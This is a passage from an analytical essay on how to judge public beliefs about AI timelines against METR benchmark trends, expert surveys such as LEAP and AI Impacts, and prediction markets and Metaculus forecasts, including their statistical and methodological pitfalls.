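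This bears on the fastest of the doubling times. Models from 2024 such as GPT-4o had horizons of five or six minutes, inside the flat stretch, so part of the steep climb since then may have been easy to achieve. The flat stretch can't explain all of the climb, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Going from there to Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later means doubling about every hundred days, or closer to every four months if Opus 4.6's horizon is taken as 7 hours.

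Task times also depend on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. METR's task times come from people who, like the contractors, are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" may take someone who knows the project a few minutes.

#### Messy work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the harshest version of the complaint that benchmarks are unrealistic. METR's tasks are marked automatically, rarely involve scarce resources and never require dealing with anyone else, and Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues had tested for part of this. They rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on both messy and clean ones.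 This is decent evidence about the rate of improvement on METR's tasks, but not on work messier than any of them.

Companies have begun to publish figures for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. By this estimate, the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, many months after METR had measured 12-hour horizons on clean tasks.

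The growth rate looks more familiar than the level. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four numbers, with every task placed at the middle of its band, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. Each curve is fitted to only two points, which is very little evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the rule that reliability lags by about a year fails on real research work.

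METR's latest results also support this view. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America, following MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment, where METR could not simply check answers against a key. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

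### The judgment inside the trend

A benchmark trend line partly reflects opinion. Each score is a measurement, but somebody has to decide which scores to connect.

Forecasts depend on where the trend line starts, and analysts choose different start dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, and excludes every model with a time horizon above 16 hours. Starting earlier provides more data but includes models built with older methods, while starting later reflects current methods but may capture only a temporary burst of progress. Kwa and colleagues' 2024–25 line moved the forecast date for month-long tasks from about 2029 to 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it rested on seven models.

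Extrapolating the trend also requires choosing the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It left out S-shaped curves because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. The data so far therefore can't rule out a later slowdown, and someone who expects one can accept the measurements and dispute only the extrapolation.

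Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes. A caterer can therefore think that AI can't yet do much of her job without contradicting the software trend. SemiAnalysis openly chooses which kinds of work its benchmark covers, leaving out government, real estate and insurance because it expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from elsewhere.

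Scoring beliefs against a trend also requires deciding which models to count. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on months of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

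Unreleased models affected that estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that the rate hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, but he says the internal models rule this out. A member of the public who saw no acceleration could therefore have been reading the public record correctly. The faster trend is also harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders have to rely on METR's account of it.

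## The case for the median expert

Another way to score public beliefs is to ask many specialists for probabilities and use the median as the standard. Anyone who draws a benchmark trend has to choose a starting year, a harness and a rule for runs in which the model cheated, and AI researchers know a good deal about such choices. A well-informed researcher can tell which tests had faulty answers and how much worse models do on messy work, and can combine all of this into one forecast, such as a 30% chance that something happens by 2035. Unlike a trend line, that forecast can go straight into the formula for excess loss.

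Most people already treat specialists this way in medicine. A patient who thinks a vaccine is far more dangerous than nearly all doctors do may turn out to be right, but until better evidence comes in, it makes sense to compare her view with theirs.

### What a median cancels

The median is the answer with as many experts above it as below it. It is useful because experts' errors partly cancel. Suppose each expert makes some errors of her own, which are as likely to be too high as too low, and shares others with everyone in her field. If the individual errors are independent and typically about 20 percentage points, averaging the estimates of 339 experts (the number in LEAP's first three surveys) reduces them to about 20/√339, or one point, and the median does nearly as well. Shared errors don't cancel, so if the whole field is 10 points too optimistic, a panel of any size will be too.

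Averaging helps even when the experts' errors are not independent. For the Brier score,

score of the average forecast = average of the experts' scores − variance of their forecasts.

Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 30%, 60% and 81%, which average 57%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.490, 0.160 and 0.036, which average 0.229, while the average forecast scores 0.185. The difference, 0.044, is the variance of the three forecasts, and it is the same if the event doesn't happen. Someone who has no idea which expert to believe can therefore expect a better score from the average forecast than from an expert picked at random, and the gain is larger the more the experts disagree.

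The equation holds exactly for the mean. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note that a simple median also does quite well in research on combining forecasts, and a few extreme answers can't move it far.

All this would be equally true of a panel of people who knew nothing about AI. Using experts as a standard for the public also requires a reason to think that the experts' shared mistakes are smaller than the public's, and economists have argued for decades about whether they are.

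### Economists and the American public

In 1996 the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University put the same questions to 1,510 members of the US public and 250 economists with doctorates. Respondents rated possible reasons why the economy was not doing better as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason at all, including foreign aid, immigration, companies sending jobs overseas, and technology displacing workers. The public rated all four as much more important than the economists did.

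Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, used the survey in a 2002 article and in his book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) to argue that the public is systematically wrong about economics, with economists' beliefs as his standard. One objection is that economists are well paid, have secure jobs and may lean towards free markets, so their answers could reflect their comfort or their politics.

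Caplan tested this reply with a regression. He turned the answers into numbers (2 for a major reason, 1 for a minor one, 0 for none) and fitted an equation to everyone's answers, roughly of the form

answer = a + b × economist + c × income + d × job security + e × ideology + …

where "economist" is 1 for economists and 0 for everybody else, and the remaining terms cover things like party, age, sex and race. The fit separates the part of the gap that goes with income or politics from b, the part that goes with being an economist. Caplan then worked out what he called the beliefs of the "enlightened public". These are the answers the equation predicts for people who have the ordinary public's incomes, jobs and politics but also have a doctorate in economics.

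Suppose the public averages 1.4 on a question and the economists 0.4. If income, job security and politics account for 0.2 of the 1.0 gap, the enlightened public answers 0.6, close to the economists. If they account for all of it, the enlightened public answers 1.4, and Caplan's critics are right.

Caplan reported that self-interest and ideology together explained less than a fifth of the average gap between economists and the public. The typical economist in the sample was a moderate Democrat, and adjusting for party and ideology alone made the gap slightly larger.

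A regression can adjust only for what the survey measured, and the main objection is that Caplan treated most of the remaining gap between economists and the public as knowledge. Economists also share textbooks, teachers and reasons for choosing the subject, which hardly anyone outside the profession shares. The survey can't distinguish a blind spot common to all economists from something they all know. Caplan answered that the burden of proof lies with the critics, who should name the bias and show that it exists. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whom to believe, but it doesn't measure how far off the economists might be.

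Another objection is that the two groups may want different things. Louis Menand, reviewing the book in the New Yorker, argued that many people would reject the economists' choices even if they understood them, because they care about protection from the downside of change. Psychologists had already found the same problem in studies of risk. Paul Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* reports that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The laypeople also considered dread and the possibility of a catastrophe, so the two groups disagreed partly about what "risk" means.

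The economists' answers weren't scored either, because no later event could settle whether jobs moving overseas were "a major reason" for the economy's troubles in 1996. Later research cast some doubt on their dismissal of that worry. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. This suggests that economists had paid too little attention to the towns that lose from trade, but it doesn't show that the public had been right. A country can gain from trade while some of its towns lose, and most of the job losses came after 1996.

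### Climate science

Expert opinion is a much stronger standard when nearly all the experts agree. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey that asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who answered, 82% said yes. Of the 77 who specialised in climate science and had recently published mostly on climate change, 75 said yes. A Gallup poll from about that time found that 58% of the US public agreed.

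Agreement rose with expertise, as we would expect if knowledge produced it. The choice of expert also barely affects the score. Someone who puts the chance at 50% has an excess loss of 0.22 against a climate scientist who is 97% sure and 0.24 against one who is 99% sure.

Climate scientists do disagree about some numbers. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom. When LEAP asked its experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, a quarter said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more, a ratio of over three. The AI range is wider even though it covers only the middle half of the experts, while the climate range covers at least two-thirds of the probability.

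Climate scientists also have the advantage of explaining warming that thermometers had already recorded, whereas AI researchers answering questions about 2040 or 2050 have no such record.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, started LEAP in June 2025. It looked for the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. Murphy and colleagues describe who took part in at least one of the first three surveys:

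| Group | Number | Where the institute looked |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry employees | 76 | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, researchers on the economics of AI |
| AI policy experts | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and policy institutes |
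| Superforecasters | 60 | People with top records in earlier tournaments |
| Public | 1,400 | Mostly participants in the institute's earlier studies |

About once a month, the panel gets five or six questions with written rules for how each will resolve. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, so panellists do best by stating what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

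The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track changes in individuals' views. In its first survey, the institute asked panellists to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, and it asked them again nine months later. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose most likely outcome was "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

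The "public" in LEAP is an unusual group. The institute invited about 2,600 people from an online survey platform who had taken part in its demanding earlier projects. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, and reweighted the answers to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education and party. But people willing to spend half an hour writing forecasts for eight dollars are probably more interested in the future than their neighbours are, and demographic weighting can't correct for that. Murphy's team checked whether careless answers explained the public's forecasts by comparing members with good and bad accuracy records in other studies. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other. This is some evidence against carelessness as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the sample thinks like the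 country.

On most questions, this public expects less from AI than the experts do. Its median forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 10%, compared with the experts' 18%. But the two groups overlap heavily. Across the questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress, a randomly chosen expert expects more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups' forecasts did not differ.

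### LEAP's forecast of AGI

In its eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system can cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel itself will decide by a later vote whether such a system exists.

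According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Asked when this would happen if it does, the median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The median expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median expert is only 80% sure that it will, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians that may come from different people. A member of the public who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 is therefore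 in line with the median expert, and scoring her against 50% would wrongly mark her as too sceptical.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, so we can compare the median expert directly with a benchmark trend. The panel was asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at the slowest of METR's doubling times, 197 days, models would reach eight hours by 2027. The public's median forecast is therefore seven years too late if scored against the experts' forecast, which is itself about three years too late if scored against the trend. The experts may have had good reasons to expect the trend to slow, or they may not have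 caught up with it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a broader group of researchers about human-level AI since 2016. Each survey goes to people who have recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the results of the latest round, which ran in December 2024. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gave the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

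The surveys ask about two milestones. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years by which the combined forecast gives each a 50% chance:

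| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some reports, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the forecast as 36.6 years, which falls near the turn of the year.)

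Experts' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Someone who expected it by 2047 in both years would have been 13 years too early by the first survey and exactly in line with the second. The latest figure also came out 21 months after the researchers gave their answers, so using it to score a poll from autumn 2026 would compare the public's current views with the experts' old ones.

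#### The same researchers, two questions

The gap between the two columns is stranger than the changes from row to row. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job that way too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in 2023 the researchers put it 69 years later.

The survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, so the delay before full automation shouldn't come from economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a requirement for it. According to Portfolio, the team behind the latest round doesn't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute. One likely cause is the order of the questions. Before researchers were asked about full automation, they were asked about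 particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then asked to think of a job that would be among the last to go. It is easier to agree that machines will do "every task" in the abstract than to picture a machine replacing a particular surgeon.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. The survey asked some researchers for the years in which the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. The second format tends to produce later dates. Sarma's group estimates that such framing effects shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years within a single definition.

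A member of the public who expects machines to be able to do everything people do by about 2080 is therefore 33 years too late by one answer from the 2023 survey and 36 years too early by the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* tries to solve this by combining the answers to both questions into one estimate. It also finds that people have reported the earlier date far more often than the later one, so most readers of news about what AI researchers expect have seen only the answer that suggests faster progress.

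#### The average of the curves

AI Impacts calculates its headline dates by fitting a probability curve to each researcher's replies, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year is not really the median researcher's answer. If three researchers give high-level machine intelligence a 90%, a 30% and a 30% chance by 2047, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047, even though two of the three think it unlikely by then. The reanalysis that combines the two questions uses medians. LEAP's main figures are also medians, so an AI Impacts date and a LEAP date would differ somewhat even if the two groups held identical views about the same event.

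### The spread behind the median

LEAP panellists each give a range as well as a central estimate, which lets Murphy and colleagues split the total variance in forecasts into the sum of two parts. The first is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures how unsure they are individually. The second is the variance of their central estimates, which measures how much they disagree.

Across the questions where the variation in forecasts can be broken down, 51% comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from individual experts' own uncertainty. For AI-assisted work hours in 2030, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The published breakdown for that question is 47% disagreement and 53% individual uncertainty, which implies that the experts' central estimates have a standard deviation of about 15 points and that a typical expert's own uncertainty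 is about 16. So switching to a different expert changes the forecast by about as much as a typical expert thinks her own forecast could be off.

The public's median answer to that question is 10%, which is within the middle half of the experts' answers (9% to 30%). Someone who answers 10% may still be wrong, but about a quarter of the experts are at least as sceptical.

The disagreement is larger on some long-range questions. On the Millennium Prize question, where substantial help from AI also counts, the experts' median was 60%, with quartiles of 30% and 81%. This is how three members of the public would score against an expert at each of those points:

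| Belief | Excess loss against 30% | Against 60% | Against 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The person at 20% is almost exactly right when scored against one quarter of the panel and badly wrong when scored against another. Only the person at 50% scores tolerably against all three standards.

Forecasts also vary with where researchers live. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence within 30 years and North Americans within 74. It's hard to think of evidence about AI that was available in Asia but not in North America, so most of that gap probably reflects something other than knowledge of the field.

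AI researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that it does and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it. The poll defined AGI more loosely than LEAP does, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A small online poll by a news outlet is weak evidence of the exact shares, but if even a tenth of researchers think that AGI is already here, the disagreement is partly about what the term means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds disagreement on narrower matters, including how far and how soon AI will advance in specialised scientific fields by 2030.

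### Objections to the panel

#### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts surveys people who publish, which leaves out many who build the strongest systems. Portfolio describes researchers at the leading companies as probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences the survey draws its names from. LEAP has a similar shortage. Employees of the top AI laboratories were 18% of the people it initially set out to reach and 8% of those who answered.

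Staff at AI laboratories have seen models that outsiders haven't, and some laboratory leaders expect AGI within a few years, far sooner than the median panellist does. If the people closest to the evidence are the real experts, a broad panel's median forecast puts AGI too late.

Defenders of the broad panel point out that computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts in LEAP, and that the differences were rarely statistically significant. Each group had 68 to 119 people who disagreed widely among themselves, so a moderate difference between groups could easily have gone undetected. But if industry employees as a group shared the laboratory leaders' timelines, the difference would probably have shown up. Laboratory leaders are also a handful of people with unusual incentives, which makes them a poor choice as the only experts.

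#### Financial interest

AI researchers gain when people believe that AI will matter, because their salaries, grants and company shares depend on that belief. Laboratory leaders also raise money from investors, who like to hear that large returns are close.

Caplan's approach suggests testing for this by comparing experts who have a stake with people who don't. LEAP allows a rough version of that comparison. Economists and policy researchers hold few shares in AI companies, and their forecasts are much the same as those of industry employees. Superforecasters have less of a professional stake than any of these groups, and their AGI forecast differs from the experts' by three years. On the other questions, superforecasters tend to expect slightly less progress, so if financial interest inflates the experts' forecasts, the effect is probably modest.

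The test has a gap because economists who study AI and policy researchers whose job is to prepare for it also have careers that depend on AI being important. The superforecasters are therefore the best comparison group, but there are only 60 of them.

#### Self-selection

People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it. Researchers also choose whether to answer surveys. The AI Impacts response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. LEAP's was lower still, with about 280 participants from a list of about 4,000. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

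Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. For the 2023 round, the authors compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar.

LEAP tried to correct the problem by reweighting its respondents. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes risks from advanced AI especially seriously, compared with 14% of the people the institute had invited. The institute reduced their weighted share to 12%, so each of them counted for about a third as much as a respondent without such ties. The main results hardly changed.

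This is decent evidence that one well-known group didn't drive the results. But reweighting, like Caplan's regression, can only adjust for recorded traits. If people who are excited about AI are more likely to reply than others of the same age, job and affiliation, the weighted median is still too high. Nobody knows how large that effect is, and its direction isn't obvious, since the busiest people at the leading laboratories may be both the most excited and the least likely to answer.

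#### Knowing AI and forecasting it

Someone can understand how neural networks work without being good at predicting what companies will build by 2035. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than simple rules such as assuming present conditions would continue, and that the most famous tended to do worse. Tetlock later helped develop the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters, and he is one of LEAP's authors.

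LEAP includes superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, to see whether they disagree with the specialists, and mostly they don't. Where the two groups agree, it makes little difference which one we score the public against. But their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because superforecasters read the same papers and news as the specialists and may partly defer to them. Superforecasters also earned their records mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, so those records are little evidence of their skill on questions about 2050.

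The more direct test is to score the panel's forecasts as its questions resolve. LEAP began in 2025, so for now this can only show how well its members forecast about a year ahead.

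## The case for prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Expert surveys can be months out of date by the time a poll is scored against them, while prediction markets and forecasting platforms update their numbers every day. They also let anyone who thinks the current number is wrong act on that belief, which is the main argument for using them as a standard. Someone who thinks a market price is too low can buy at that price and make money if she is right, an option she doesn't have when she disagrees with an expert panel's median.

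### How trading produces a probability

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The best-known real-money markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency. If a contract costs 40 cents, people usually read the price as a 40% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to get back an average of 60 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks 40% is too high can pay 60 cents for the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen.

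In 2024 a French trader known as Théo thought that pollsters were underestimating support for Donald Trump. He commissioned his own polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and bet tens of millions of dollars on Polymarket that Trump would win. His bets raised the price of a Trump win before anyone else had seen the polls, and he made a large profit. He may have been lucky, since it was one election, but he had a strong financial reason to find better evidence.

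### How Metaculus produces one

Metaculus is a forecasting platform without trading. Forecasters enter a probability or, for a question about when something will happen, a probability distribution over dates. The site combines these into a community forecast, giving recent entries more weight. Once the question resolves, the site scores everyone with a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. It also compares forecasters with each other, so a forecaster has to depart from the crowd and be right to gain reputation.

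Prediction markets and forecasting platforms do well on questions that resolve within months under clear rules. In 2026, 99 Metaculus forecasters predicted how full Italy's gas storage would be on 15 May. Their median was 54.7%, and the actual level was 54.26%. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the University of Iowa's small real-money market with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, and found the market closer to the final result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures opinion on the day and isn't meant as a forecast. When they adjusted the polls for the way early leads usually shrink, the polls were more accurate than the market.

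In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues ran a closer test of the choice between a market and an expert panel. They asked researchers whether published psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments, then let the same researchers trade on the answers. The market prices were on the right side of 50% for 71% of the findings, compared with 58% for the survey. Later studies of this kind found a smaller advantage, so trading probably helps somewhat, but not enough to make a survey of the same people useless.

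### What the Metaculus AGI questions ask

Metaculus has two long-running questions about artificial general intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* followed that August. To count, a single system has to pass all the tests in its column:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
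|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions |
| Knowledge | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret; a score in the top quarter on the maths part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions |
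| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems solved at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

These rules let judges settle the question, but they also make it different from the one most people have in mind. For example, no AI company earns anything by showing that its chatbot can learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game, in under 100 hours, so the first question could stay open long after AI systems have passed everything else on the list. In March 2025, traders in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, put the chance at 29%. One trader bet against it because of the video game and the rule that one system must do everything, but those requirements came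 from another site. The Manifold market was supposed to depend on what industry experts agreed.

Some of the rules may also be too easy to meet. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous* argues that a developer could train an existing model such as GPT-5 further on SAT maths, common-sense sentences and the video game. The result would be a single system that could pass those tests without being any more general than before.

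The stronger question can be resolved by a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of a small committee. The official date is the day the developers first described the system in public, even if the judges decide months later. The weaker question has a similar rule about dates, which probably explains why, on 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters still gave a 25% chance that the answer was 23 September 2026 or earlier. Some of them evidently thought that a qualifying system already existed and that the judges would recognise it later, though others may just have left old forecasts in place.

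### How the medians moved

These are the Metaculus medians on five dates. Half of the pooled probability falls before each median.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | not recorded |
| 20 October 2025 | May 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

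The forecast for weakly general AI hardly moved over the whole period, but it jumped five months within ten days in October 2025. In the same ten days, the forecast for the first general AI system moved four months in the opposite direction. Short-term moves of this size are probably noise, so a scorer should average the forecasts over several weeks.

The forecast for the stronger question changed more. Between October 2025 and October 2026, its median moved two and a half years earlier and forecasters became more certain. In October 2025, the middle half of the probability spanned almost 17 years, from October 2028 to June 2045. A year later, it spanned about eight and a half years, from March 2028 to October 2036.

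Earlier changes had been much larger. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, compared with October 2042 a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. The median later moved to 2027. Scored against these medians, someone who consistently believed 2027 would have been 23 years too early, then a year too late, then about right.

Fast updating is useful when the news is important. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, roughly a system that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Before the METR estimate, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The October medians in the table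 predate both the estimate and the response.

### Markets on AGI

Real-money prices on AGI exist but are harder to interpret. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and that Polymarket's price implied a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. It doesn't report the trading volume, and a price based on a few hundred dollars of trading deserves much less weight than one based on millions.

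Manifold publishes trading volumes, but in play money. Its market *AGI When?*, which depends on a demanding Turing test, had about 1,100 traders, 1.1 million units of trading and an expected year of 2046. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, had 23 traders, 12,000 units of trading and an expected year of 2036. These expected years are averages, so comparing them directly with Metaculus medians would be a mistake. Traders on the copied question can bet on years as late as 2100. If half of the probability is on 2030 and half is spread evenly from 2031 to 2100, the median is about 2030 but the average is about 2048.

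### Contracts that pay in seven years

Long dates cause a different problem for market prices. Suppose that everyone believes a milestone has a 50% chance of happening within seven years, and a contract will pay 1 dollar at the end of the seven years if it does. A buyer has to tie up her money until then. In a savings account at 4% interest, 38 cents would grow to 50 cents over the same period, so the contract is worth only

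0.50 / 1.04⁷ ≈ 0.38 dollars

to her. If buyers set the price, it will be 38 cents, and someone who reads it as a probability will understate what they believe by 12 points.

People betting against the milestone face the same problem. They will pay no more than 38 cents for the opposite contract. The two contracts together always pay 1 dollar, so their prices add up to about a dollar, and the opposite contract falls to 38 cents only when the first one rises to 62. At any price between 38 and 62 cents, a trader who thinks the milestone has a 50% chance does better with the savings account, and so doesn't trade to move the price. If two people take opposite sides at 50 cents and hold their contracts to the end, both can expect to beat the savings account only if one puts the chance above 66% and the other puts it below 34%.

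The effect can also make unlikely events look more likely. Suppose every trader gives the milestone a 10% chance, but the price is 30 cents. Betting against it costs 70 cents and returns 90 cents on average after seven years, or about 3.7% a year. A trader who can get 4% elsewhere won't make that bet. A member of the public who also says 10% would then have an excess loss of 0.04 when scored against the market price, even though every trader agrees with her.

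Exchanges can fix much of this by paying interest on money in open positions. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, and Polymarket later did the same for some of its long-dated contracts. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, the contract is worth 50 cents again. Traders also don't have to hold a contract for seven years. Someone who expects others to agree with her within months can buy now and sell when they do. Such trades help correct a price that news will soon prove wrong, but do little when nothing is likely to change people's minds for years.

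Metaculus avoids the interest problem because forecasters don't tie up money, but delay still weakens their incentive. The two AGI questions officially close in December 2199 and January 2200, and nobody gets a final score until they resolve. A forecaster who checks the site mostly to improve her score has little reason to update a forecast about 2035.

### Small markets and interested traders

A small market may also lack traders who would correct a bad price. Only seven people had traded on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which had a price of 76%.

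Some traders also have other reasons to care about the price. An investor in AI companies benefits if people think AGI is close, and she can move a thin market with little money. Defenders reply that when a manipulator pushes a price away from the truth, other traders can profit by betting against her. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate US election markets and found that the effects rarely lasted long. But many people watch election markets, and a market with 23 traders might not have anyone ready to bet against a manipulator. Traders with a stake in AI can also improve a price. An AI company employee who has seen the next model's test results knows more than the public, and her trades would move the price in the right direction, although her employer may forbid them.

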